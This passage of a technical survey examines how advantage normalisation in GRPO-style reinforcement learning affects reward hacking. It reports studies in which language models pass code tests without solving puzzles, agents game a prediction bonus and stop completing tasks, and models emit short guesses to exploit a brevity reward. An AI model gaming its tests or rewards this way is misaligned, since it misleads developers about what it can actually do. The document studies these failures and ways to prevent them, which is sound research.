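An output that wins every comparison by exploiting the judge is still reinforced more than any other in its group. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of noise by flipping 10 per cent of the judge's decisions at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. This test doesn't cover exploits, because random flips mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference for dark images would not.

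The comparisons also slow down the reward computation. With groups of eight, it took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with groups of sixteen, 22 seconds instead of 5.

### Making large advantages count for more

Sun and colleagues go in nearly the opposite direction. They leave out the group's standard deviation and raise the centred score to a power above 1 while keeping its sign:

Aᵢ = sign(rᵢ − r̄) · |rᵢ − r̄|^(1+γ), with γ > 0.

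They then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch to keep the step size stable. They reason that small advantages are mostly noise and large ones are mostly real, so large advantages should get more than proportional weight. In their derivation, this is equivalent to measuring policy changes less strictly for responses with large advantages, so the probabilities of those responses can change more in one step. They call the method super-linear advantage shaping (SLAS).

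In the CLIPScore example, the best image scores 0.015 above the mean in the wider group and 0.0015 above it in the narrower one. With centring alone, the push towards the best image is therefore ten times as large in the wider group, and with γ = 1 it is a hundred times as large.

The comparison method was DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models that divides by the group's standard deviation. Both methods used the same mix of HPS-v2.1 and CLIPScore as the reward. The benchmarks were GenEval and UniGenBench++, a successor to UniGenBench with short and long prompts.

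| | Original model | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, UniGenBench++ short prompts | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| FLUX.1 Dev, UniGenBench++ long prompts | 69.2 | 65.7 | 68.3 |

On FLUX.1 Dev, DanceGRPO lowered all three scores. SLAS did better than DanceGRPO on each, but still ended below the original model on long prompts. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the short prompts in the training data. SLAS also reached higher HPS-v2.1 and CLIPScore values during training, so its advantage did not come simply from optimising the proxy less.

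This comparison changes both the divisor and the power, so it is unclear which one helped. The power is also risky if the reward model makes large errors. In the earlier group where an exploit raises the top score from 1.3 to 13, the push on that response grows 1.3-fold with group normalisation and 60-fold with centring alone. With γ = 1, it grows about 3,500-fold if the batch's divisor stays the same. SLAS suits a reward model with many small errors, while group normalisation limits the damage from a single large error.

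### Errors that reverse the push

When a response's score is close to the baseline, a small error in the score can reverse the sign of the response's advantage. A response with a true advantage of −0.05 and an error of +0.1 has a measured advantage of +0.05, so training makes it more likely instead of less. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that such sign reversals often cause reward hacking.

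They estimate how easily each sign could flip. A typical reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers h, its features, and computes the score as w · h + b, where w is a set of learned weights. The centred advantage of response j is then w · (hⱼ − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average features. Changing the weights by a vector of length d changes this advantage by at most d‖hⱼ − h̄‖, so the smallest change that can flip the sign has length

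Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖.

A small scoring error can flip the sign of an advantage if the advantage is small or the response's features are far from the rest of the group's. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by a weight of 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε sets how much error to allow for. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.3 and ε is 0.05. If one is at a distance of 2 from the average features, its Δ is 0.3/2 = 0.15 and its weight is 0.67. If the other is at a distance of 10, its Δ is 0.3/10 = 0.03 and its weight is −0.67, so training discourages it despite its above-average score.

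Ono and colleagues describe this as down-weighting, but it also reverses some updates. They set ε in each batch so that a chosen share of responses has Δ below ε. In one set of experiments the share was 40 per cent, so 40 per cent of the updates changed direction, however accurate the reward model was.

The experiments follow the design of Gao and colleagues, with a stronger model supplying the true reward. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the two smallest policies on summaries and the smaller policy on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the larger policies. The comparison method was Dr. GRPO, which centres the scores without dividing them. The table gives the share of responses that the judge preferred to a reference response.

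| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

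SignCert-PO did best where the reward model was weakest. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it was no better than Dr. GRPO, and a rival method that changes reward model training reached 78.3 per cent. The researchers chose every method's settings by its win rate under the judge. A developer without access to the true reward could not tune this way and might see smaller gains.

In the summary task, Dr. GRPO's proxy reward kept rising while its true reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. With SignCert-PO, accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent and the final true reward was higher than Dr. GRPO's peak, so even stopping Dr. GRPO at its peak would have given a lower true reward. For Pythia 1B, the final true reward averaged −8.4 with SignCert-PO and −12.7 with Dr.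 GRPO. When the researchers cut the KL penalty to a tenth of its usual strength, the true reward collapsed under both methods.

The experiments support SignCert-PO more than they support the explanation for it. In a centred update, an error of 0.1 changes the push by 0.1 whether the advantage goes from −0.05 to +0.05 or from 1.00 to 1.10, so an error that flips the sign does no more damage on average than one that doesn't. SignCert-PO may work mainly because it holds back updates on responses with unusual features, where a reward model is more likely to be wrong. Dividing by the group's standard deviation wouldn't flip any signs, but in a group with close scores it would make a wrong push as large as a right one.

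Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a large error in one response's score can also flip the signs of other responses' advantages by moving the mean. In the group where an exploit raises one score from 1.3 to 13, the response with a score of 1.2 goes from slightly above the mean to far below it.

The Dr. GRPO results also show that over-optimisation can occur without the division amplifying small differences. On AlpacaFarm, training with centring alone left both policies worse than before.

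### The case for keeping the division

The main argument for dividing by each group's standard deviation is that it keeps step sizes comparable across prompts. A reward model might spread its scores over a range of 10 on questions about cooking and a range of 1 on questions about tax law, even though the answers differ equally in quality. With centring alone, the cooking questions would dominate training. If the scores are reliable, dividing corrects this and adds little noise.

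Sun and colleagues give a related reason to keep some form of normalisation. If the scale of the rewards changes and nothing compensates, the updates can become so large that training breaks down, or so small that the model barely learns. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation fixes this, but not the imbalance between cooking and tax law.

Implementations already add a tiny constant to the divisor, and enlarging it offers a compromise. In the earlier two-prompt example, a constant of 0.3 would reduce the typical push to 0.77 for the prompt whose responses differ in quality and to 0.27 for the prompt whose responses are nearly equal. Groups with widely spread scores would still have similar weights, while groups with very close scores would count for less.

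Whether this is better than full normalisation depends on why the spread differs between prompts. Developers could test this by having a stronger judge compare pairs of responses from groups with narrow and wide spreads. If the judge agrees with the reward model much more often in the wide groups, the spread contains information about quality, and dividing by it removes that information. If agreement is about the same in both, the spread mostly reflects the reward model's scale, and dividing by it is reasonable.

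## Programs that pass the test without solving the task

In programming tasks, the reward usually depends on whether a response passes an automatic test. Such a test has little of the random noise found in a learned score, but it can be systematically flawed. Some responses pass by interfering with the test or altering the problem, and these hacks earn the same reward as a real solution.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment that measures the proxy reward and the true reward separately. The model writes a program that must combine given numbers into a target number. The proxy reward records whether the program's test passes, and the true reward checks the arithmetic against the original puzzle. When the researchers trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to pass the test without solving the puzzle. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct,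 ended up doing this in about 60 per cent of its responses.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this environment and LeetCode programming problems to study how to stop hacking once it has begun. They assume that a stronger, reliable check exists but takes too many resources to run on every response. An audit runs this check on a response that has passed the ordinary test, and a hack that fails the audit gets a lower reward.

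| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B, training a small adapter | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training all parameters |
| Prompts per step × responses per prompt | 16 × 16 | 32 × 8 |
| Share of hacks at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Reward for a pass | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reward for an ordinary failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Share of passes audited | 33% | 28% |

Each run lasted 40 steps, and the hacking rates below are averages over the last ten. The main comparisons use three runs with different random seeds, but many of the others use only one.

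### How the group baseline treats a spreading hack

GRPO's baseline rises with every pass, whether the response is a solution or a hack. If k of the G responses in a group pass and the rest are ordinary failures, the normalised advantage of a pass is

√( (G−1)(G−k) / (Gk) ).

The values are slightly smaller than in the earlier examples because this training code divides by G−1 instead of G when computing the variance. The table covers the case where every pass is a hack. The total push is the advantage of a pass multiplied by k/16. The centred values use a reward difference of 1.

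| Passes in a group of 16 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised advantage of a pass | 3.75 | 1.68 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total push, normalised | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Total push, centring only | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 |

As hacking spreads, each hack moves the policy less, but more responses are hacks. Their combined effect therefore grows until half the group's responses are hacks, then declines. Once every response is a hack, all advantages are zero, so the update neither reinforces the hack nor removes it.

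The extra weight that the division gives to hard prompts also helps a model learn to cheat on them. A hack that appears once in sixteen responses gets about half the maximum push with the division, compared with about a quarter with centring alone.

A hack also changes the advantages of the other responses in its group. Suppose a group contains four correct answers, each with an advantage of 1.68, and twelve failures, each with an advantage of −0.56. If eight of the failures become hacks, the same correct answers get only a third of the reinforcement, because their advantage falls to 0.56. The advantage of the four remaining failures falls to −1.68. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by giving less weight to poorly supported scores.

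None of this happens until the policy produces a hack. Khalifa and colleagues found that demonstrations could supply the first hacks. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned models on about 15,600 example solutions, roughly 1.2 per cent of which were hacks. Several models that had not previously hacked then learned to do so, and one reached a hacking rate of 96 per cent.

### When the hacked share grows

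A hack and a correct answer to the same prompt have the same advantage, so the advantages alone do not determine which becomes dominant. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study what does in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, which covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check supplies the reward. They assume exact gradients and a check that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones.

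Let p_G be the probability of a correct answer, p_H the probability of a hack, and p their sum, the pass rate. The hacked share is q = p_H/p. Since p_G = p(1−q), correctness changes at the rate

(1−q) dp/dt − p dq/dt.

The first term is the gain from a rising pass rate, and the second is the loss from hacks making up a larger share of passes. Correctness can therefore improve for a while even as that share grows, but it falls once the loss exceeds the gain.

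To find out when the hacked share grows, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the averages of ∇log π over correct answers, hacks and rejected responses. The log of the ratio p_H/p_G then changes at the rate

p(1−p) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

Moya and colleagues call the second term in the brackets hack bias. It is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with the hacked share, so hacking can make further hacking more likely. The first term, leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative and large enough to make the hacked share fall.

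If each of the three kinds of response has its own softmax logit, the whole expression reduces to (1−p)(p_H − p_G), so the more common kind of pass grows relative to the other. The same drift split two equally rewarded answers 90 to 10 in the earlier three-answer example.

In bandits with shared features and an initial pass rate of two thirds, the change in correctness depended on the initial hacked share. At 10 per cent, correctness rose throughout. At 30 per cent it rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell from the start. The features of the rejected responses also mattered. With the initial hacked share fixed at 30 per cent, changing only those features could prevent the fall.

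Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to a rule, but checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a mostly wrong hint that would pass this check. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the average pass rate on test prompts rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while correctness fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. The pattern was the same across all five seeds.

Hacks made up 39.1 per cent of responses at the start, already more than correct answers, so the three-logit formula predicts a fall in correctness. However, starting from the same probabilities, it predicts a fall only to about 28 per cent by the time 99.4 per cent of responses pass. Most of the collapse must have another cause. Perhaps learning to get the last two digits right also taught the model to copy the hint.

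The baseline cancels out of these averages. With only two reward values, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of the average update on a prompt but not its direction. On a single prompt, with small enough steps, the policy therefore follows the same path at a different speed, and the hacked share at any given pass rate would be the same with or without the division.

When training uses many prompts, changing their relative weights can alter the path it takes. Li and colleagues audited passes from the first five steps on LeetCode. Hacks made up 55 to 63 per cent of the audited passes in the groups with the fewest passes, compared with 44 to 46 per cent in randomly chosen groups. Giving extra weight to groups with few passes could therefore favour hacking, but groups with few failures gain just as much weight, so the net effect is uncertain.

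Moya and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to tell from the training record which passes are hacks. Two tasks can use the same check but differ in which accepted answers are correct. Training looks identical in both, so an update that removes hacks in one removes correct answers in the other. This limit applies to any baseline or divisor computed from the proxy reward. Reliably reducing hacks without reducing correct answers requires more information, such as audits.

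### Penalties that cancel and penalties that reverse

An obvious choice is to give a caught hack the same reward as an ordinary failure. If all the passes in a group are hacks and the audit catches them all, every response gets the same reward and every advantage is zero. The penalty stops that group from reinforcing the hack, but doesn't make the hack less likely.

Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack a reward as far below that of a failure as the reward for a pass is above it. If a pass gets a and a failure gets b, a caught hack gets 2b − a. The table shows the effect in a LeetCode group of four hacks and twelve ordinary failures.

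| Reward for each hack | Normalised advantage of a hack | Normalised advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | 1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (ordinary failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected) | −1.68 | 0.56 |

Even when the audit covered every pass in LeetCode runs, the ordinary failure reward left hacking at 21.1, 1.4 and 8.4 per cent in three seeds, while the reflected penalty eliminated it in all three. Hacking persisted under the ordinary reward partly because a response can attempt the hack and also solve the problem. The stronger check correctly accepts such a response, so training keeps reinforcing the attempt along with the solution. With the reflected penalty, attempts fell to at most 0.12 per cent of responses.

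For such a group, dividing by the standard deviation makes the size of the penalty almost irrelevant. Any reward clearly below 0.5 gives the hacks an advantage of about −1.68. With centring alone, their negative advantage would be a quarter as large under a penalty of −0.25 as under one of −2.5. In a normalised LeetCode run with one seed, a penalty of −0.25 was also enough to suppress hacking.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also undo a mild penalty. Khalifa and colleagues deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward of 1 for a detected hack, which still left it above the 0 for a failure. In a group of only hacks and failures, the division gives each hack the same advantage as if there had been no deduction. The deduction does have an effect when the group includes a correct answer. With two correct answers, four hacks and two failures, a deduction of 0.75 leaves each hack with 0.25,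 below the group mean of 0.375, so training discourages hacking.

These deductions nevertheless brought hacking below 20 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the largest worked best. The model could already solve many of the puzzles, so its groups often contained correct answers. Such deductions would probably be much less effective on problems that the model can hardly ever solve.

### The cap on a penalty

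The cap on normalised advantages also limits penalties, so in a group of eight no advantage can fall below −7/√8, or about −2.47. As the penalty on one response grows, its advantage approaches this limit and the advantage of each of the other seven approaches 1/√8, or about +0.35. Those seven include any hacks that the audit missed, so a severe penalty for one hack can reinforce others in the same group.

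This causes trouble for a standard way of correcting partial audits, called inverse-propensity weighting. If the audit checks each pass with a probability of 28 per cent, the method divides the deduction for a caught hack by 0.28, so that the caught hacks also stand in for the missed ones. In Countdown-Code, the reward for a caught hack becomes

1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94.

With centring alone, this gives the same average update as auditing every pass, because a centred advantage changes in proportion to the rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this proportionality. For example, if a group contains four hacks and four failures and the audit catches one hack, the caught hack has a normalised advantage of −2.42, each missed hack +0.59 and each failure +0.17.

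To find the total push on the hacks in this group, we multiply each hack's advantage by its share of the group, as before, and average over all possible audit outcomes. The total is +0.47 without audits and −0.47 with a full audit. With inverse-propensity weighting and the division, it is +0.02, so the correction removes almost all of the reinforcement but does not reverse it.

Li and colleagues compared training with and without the division under two corrections. The first audited passes at random and used inverse-propensity weighting. The second audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, and gave the hacks it caught the reflected reward of −0.8. The table shows one seed of each on Countdown-Code.

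| Correction | Divided by the group's standard deviation? | Hacks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passes, inverse-propensity weighting | Yes | 19.06% | 42.5% |
| Random passes, inverse-propensity weighting | No | 0.82% | 38.7% |
| Groups with fewest passes, reflected penalty | Yes | 0.08% | 43.2% |
| Groups with fewest passes, reflected penalty | No | 0.00% | 54.3% |

The division weakened the first correction, as expected from the arithmetic, but made no practical difference to hacking under the second. When whole groups are audited, no missed hack shares a group with a caught one, so none benefits from the other's penalty. The result for the second correction held in two more seeds. The first correction was tested with only one pair of runs, and the run with more hacking also had slightly more correct answers.

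A LeetCode experiment that audited only 10 per cent of passes supports the same explanation. The reflected penalty of −2.5 failed in two seeds, leaving hacking at 40.2 and 45.0 per cent. Increasing the penalty to −11.5 suppressed hacking for about fifteen steps, but it returned and reached 44.9 per cent with further training. When the researchers kept the penalty at −2.5 and multiplied its effect by 3.1 after the division, hacking fell to 0.04 per cent. The last two results come from one seed each. A larger penalty adds little because the divisor grows with it, which caps the change in the advantages. Multiplying that change after the division avoids the cap.

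### Where to spend the audits, and what they cost in accuracy

Li and colleagues audit the groups with the fewest passes first because a missed hack has the largest advantage there. On LeetCode, they compared this with auditing whole groups in random order, using the same penalty and limiting audits to 33 per cent of passes in both cases. Their method reduced hacking to at most 0.16 per cent in all three seeds. With random groups, hacking ended between 36 and 52 per cent, compared with 53 per cent in a run without audits. The targeted method also used about half as many audits, because the limit was a share of passes and there were fewer passes once hacking had stopped.

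On 119 held-out LeetCode problems, the targeted models hacked in 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of responses and the randomly audited models in 49 to 62 per cent. The two groups did not differ detectably in accuracy. Hacking had displaced few correct answers in this environment, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in hacking.

On 1,000 held-out Countdown-Code problems, the targeted models, trained with the division, were 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points more accurate than models trained with inverse-propensity weighting and no division, although both methods had nearly eliminated hacking. Models trained with a full audit were within about two points of the targeted models in all three seeds, but the targeted method needed only 28 per cent as many audits. Inverse-propensity weighting without the division has the same average update as a full audit, so its lower accuracy probably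 comes from noisier updates.

Removing the division from the targeted method raised held-out accuracy by about two points in the two seeds tested, to 54.6 and 54.2 per cent. The models also generated 18 to 30 per cent more text during training. In one seed, 18.7 per cent of the held-out answers were unusable, nearly all because they reached the length limit.

The sign of the total push on hacks was a fairly good guide to whether hacking would nearly disappear or persist during training. Li and colleagues calculated the push at the starting point of 39 runs and used its sign to predict the outcome. They were right in 33 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions they had recorded in advance. The size of the push was less informative. One auditing rule produced a more negative push than the targeted method but suppressed hacking less well. The predictions have not been compared with a simpler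 rule, and all the runs began after hacking was established.

### The missing comparison

These experiments show that dividing by the group's standard deviation can weaken a correction for hacking, but not whether the division makes hacking grow faster when there is no correction. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, every run without the division also used audits, and Moya and colleagues used the division in all their language-model runs with plain GRPO. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) isolates the division and reports a decisive effect, but in agents that receive an added bonus reward.

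A controlled experiment would start every run from the same checkpoint, with a small share of hacks, leave the proxy reward uncorrected, and train several seeds with and without the division. The step sizes would have to match, because the division could otherwise speed up hacking just by making every update larger. Comparing the share of hacks at equal pass rates would then show whether the division shifts training towards hacks or only makes it faster.

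## Bonus rewards that take over after normalisation

Long tasks often give a reward only at the end, and only for success, so developers often add a bonus for something they can measure along the way. They keep the bonus small so that it doesn't outweigh the main reward, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can make it do so anyway.

### The dark-room experiment

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, mainly on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks with at most 50 steps per attempt. Success earned 10 and failure 0, with a deduction of 0.1 for invalid actions. At each step the agent also had to predict a few features of its next observation, such as its location. Fixed rules compared the prediction with what the agent then saw and gave a score Φ between 0 and 1. The bonus at step t was

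0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

a tenth of the improvement in accuracy since the previous step. Over an attempt the intermediate scores cancel, so the bonuses add up to at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

GRPO trained the agents on groups of four attempts at the same task. At all three sizes, the bonus left them unable to do the task. The success rates below come from 140 games after training.

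| Model size (parameters) | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the bonus | 17.9% | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| Success with the bonus | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Training step at which success first reached zero | 30 | 85 | 65 |

The two larger models improved for the first 20 to 25 steps, then declined. By the end, the agents predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed nothing. The paper's title refers to a puzzle about theories in which the brain tries to minimise surprise. These theories seem to predict that a creature would stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Here, the agents could avoid the risk of a wrong prediction and a negative bonus by staying somewhere familiar instead of taking an action that led somewhere new.

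### From a small bonus to a full-sized advantage

Suppose all four attempts at a task fail, but two of them earn a bonus of 0.01. The group mean and standard deviation are both 0.005, so the normalised advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if two attempts had succeeded and earned 10 while the other two earned 0. Cutting the bonus to 0.001 doesn't change the advantages either, as long as the bonus stays well above the tiny constant in the divisor. Keeping the bonus small therefore doesn't keep its advantage small. Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies noise in close scores, but here the policy can learn to control whether it earns the bonus.

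The bonus has little effect when a group contains a success. With rewards of 10, 0.01, 0 and 0, it changes an advantage by only 0.002. But at a success rate of 20 per cent, 41 per cent of groups of four contain no success, and this rises to 81 per cent at a success rate of 5 per cent. As the success rate falls, the bonus determines the update in more groups, which lowers the success rate further.

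The training code amplified the bonus even more than this example suggests, because it normalised individual steps instead of whole attempts. A group then contains up to 200 values, so the advantage of a single step can reach about 14. In groups without a success, the measured advantages reached 5 to 9 in either direction. Reducing the bonus coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 and 0.01 did not shrink these advantages, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1 per cent or less.

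Several changes prevented the collapse in the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Success on 140 games |
|---|---|
| No bonus, divided by the group's standard deviation | 42.9% |
| Bonus, divided by the group's standard deviation | 0.7% |
| Bonus, centring only | 52.9% |
| No bonus, centring only | 57.9% |
| Bonus and division, but leaving out groups without a success | 40.7% |
| Bonus normalised separately, with its contribution capped | 27.9% |

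Fading the bonus out before the decline began also worked, with a success rate of about 40 per cent in the checks during training. Fading it out later did not work, and removing the division after the collapse did not restore the agent's performance, presumably because there were no longer any successes to reinforce.

Amplification alone does not produce the collapse. The agent apparently also needs a way to earn the bonus without doing the task. In runs without the bonus, the division also amplified the deduction for invalid actions, and those runs did not collapse. A random bonus with the same spread as the real one cut success to 23 per cent in the checks during training, but not to zero. PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ did not collapse with the same bonus, whereas another method that divides by a group's standard deviation did. Most of these results come from one seed each, and all come from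 one family of models and one kind of bonus. The bonus did not measurably improve on a comparable run without it in any version.

### Why potential-based shaping gives no protection

The bonus looks like potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards that Andrew Ng and colleagues proved safe in 1999. The designer gives each state s a fixed number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

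to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on the starting state but not on what the policy does, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. A robot that earns a bonus for approaching its goal loses it again by walking away, so it gains nothing by going in circles.

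In the dark-room experiment, Φ scores the agent's own prediction, so two policies in the same state can have different potentials. The total bonus, 0.1 × (Φ_T − Φ₀), therefore depends on the policy, and an agent would earn most by predicting badly at first and well at the end. Without normalisation this would matter little, because the totals of two policies could differ by at most 0.2, which equals the expected reward from a two-percentage-point increase in success rate when success earns 10.

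The theorem also concerns the total reward of an attempt. If four attempts start in the same state, a true potential adds the same amount to each total, and centring removes it. When the code normalises each step separately, the individual bonuses remain in the update, as they would even with a true potential.

### The claim that zero-sum advantages prevent hacking

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) claim nearly the opposite in *ERPO*, arguing that normalising advantages within a group prevents reward hacking. Their method gives each token in a chain of reasoning its own advantage. This is the answer's GRPO advantage plus a term based on how much more probable the token has become than under the reference policy, with more weight where the model was uncertain. The method then normalises the results across the group. In their proof, they observe that the normalised advantages sum to zero and have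 a variance of 1. If the model inflates one token's advantage, the advantages of other tokens must fall by the same amount in total, so the model cannot raise the sum.

The arithmetic is right, but hacking can spread without a positive total, as long as the exploit does better than its alternatives, update after update. In the example with four failures, the advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 sum to zero and have a variance of 1, and both positive ones go to the attempts that earned the bonus. Fixing the variance enlarges the bonus to full size. The GRPO runs in which programming hacks spread also had zero-sum, normalised advantages.

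The proof does not include the true reward, so it cannot be used to tell an exploit from good work. The experiments do not test this difference either, because they measure accuracy on mathematics problems with a reliable checker. At 7 billion parameters, average accuracy was 20.7 per cent with ERPO and 19.4 per cent with GRPO.

ERPO gets better protection from multiplying the token-level term by the sign of the answer's ordinary advantage. If every answer in a group fails, that advantage is zero and the extra term vanishes, which removes the situation that made the dark-room agents fail.

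### Adding several rewards together

When training adds several rewards and normalises the sum, the reward that varies most dominates the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ and σ are the standard deviations of that reward and of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Leaving out the division by σ doesn't help, because that division rescales both rewards alike. MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

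They tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and one for readability. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared the translations with those of the original model. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| | Original model | GRPO | Centring only | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Readability score | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
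| Win rate against the original | 50% | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

Training with GRPO led the model to leave some text in English, and the readability formula rated that text as very easy Japanese. In a similar test with Chinese, 69 per cent of outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 6 per cent after MO-GRPO and 15 per cent before training.

Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language worked almost as well. GRPO's win rate on the Chinese task was then 71.5 per cent, compared with 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO. Scaling the two rewards by fixed values measured in advance also prevented the hacking on the Japanese task. The benefit therefore seems to come from putting the rewards on comparable scales rather than from recalculating the scale for every group.

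Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same separate normalisation and then normalise the summed advantages over the batch. They argue that GRPO loses distinctions between combinations of rewards. Suppose a group has two responses and two rewards of 0 or 1. Under GRPO, a response gets the same advantage whether it beats the other on both rewards or beats it on one and ties on the other. GDPO gives it twice the advantage in the first case. They also say that GDPO can separate three responses with rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one measure and 0, 0, 1 on the other, but the two normalised rewards cancel exactly for every response.

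GDPO and GRPO were each tested in five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that calls software tools. GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and produced the correct output format in 80.7 per cent of cases, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO. With centring alone, the model never learned the format.

Separate normalisation is a problem when a reward is small on purpose, because it enlarges that reward. In the group where one attempt earns 10 for success and another earns only the 0.01 bonus, both attempts get an advantage of 1.73 − 0.58 = 1.15. GRPO enlarges a tiny bonus only in groups where every attempt gets the same main reward, while separate normalisation does so in any group where the bonus varies. Developers can lower the bonus's weight again after normalisation, but the capped version in the dark-room experiment still did worse than training without the bonus.

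### When the easier reward wins

Equal influence is also a problem if one reward is much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, accuracy fell from 55.4 per cent to 50.2 with GRPO and 53.1 with GDPO. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, GDPO's accuracy rose to 57.7 per cent, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2 per cent to 12.3.

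In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found a much more severe failure with a 200-token limit. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved a problem in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Problems solved | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity, GRPO | 22.0% | 9 |
| Correctness plus brevity, centring only | 21.2% | 9 |
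| Correctness plus brevity, MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity rewarded only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

When the rewards were simply added, the model wrote only a guess. The summed reward causes this, not normalisation, because a guess always earns the point for brevity, while a long solution that is right 60 per cent of the time earns 0.6 points on average. In Li and colleagues' simulation, even exact policy gradient favoured the easier reward.

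Weighting correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1 should reverse the preference, since the long solution would then earn 0.54 on average and a wrong guess 0.1. But in a group with no correct answer, short answers earn 0.1 and long ones 0, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight. The weighted reward still reduced Qwen3-4B to nine-token guesses. In another test, a flawed grader gave a bonus for negative answers. Every bonus weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made almost all of Qwen3-1.7B's answers negative, while a weight of 0.1 was harmless on Qwen3-4B. These weighted runs all divided by the standard deviation, so they don't show how much of the failure the division caused.

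The method in the last row of the table, trust-anchored gating, gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 1 for a correct short one. When only answers that were both correct and short were rewarded, the model again solved just 22 per cent of problems. If it is unclear which reward should take priority, Li and colleagues train briefly on each one alone and choose the one that changes the model least per token. This procedure picked correctness in every test, but they acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee that a reward is trustworthy.

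Gating also removes the bonus in groups where every attempt fails. That would have protected the dark-room agents, but it takes away the guidance that developers want when they add step-by-step bonuses to hard tasks.

### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

In these cases the damage comes from the division or from summing the rewards. Subtracting the group mean can also distort training if a response's reward depends on the other responses, as with a diversity bonus. Subtracting a baseline is guaranteed to leave the average update unchanged only if the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response. An unusual response changes the other responses' bonuses, and therefore the group mean used as its own baseline.

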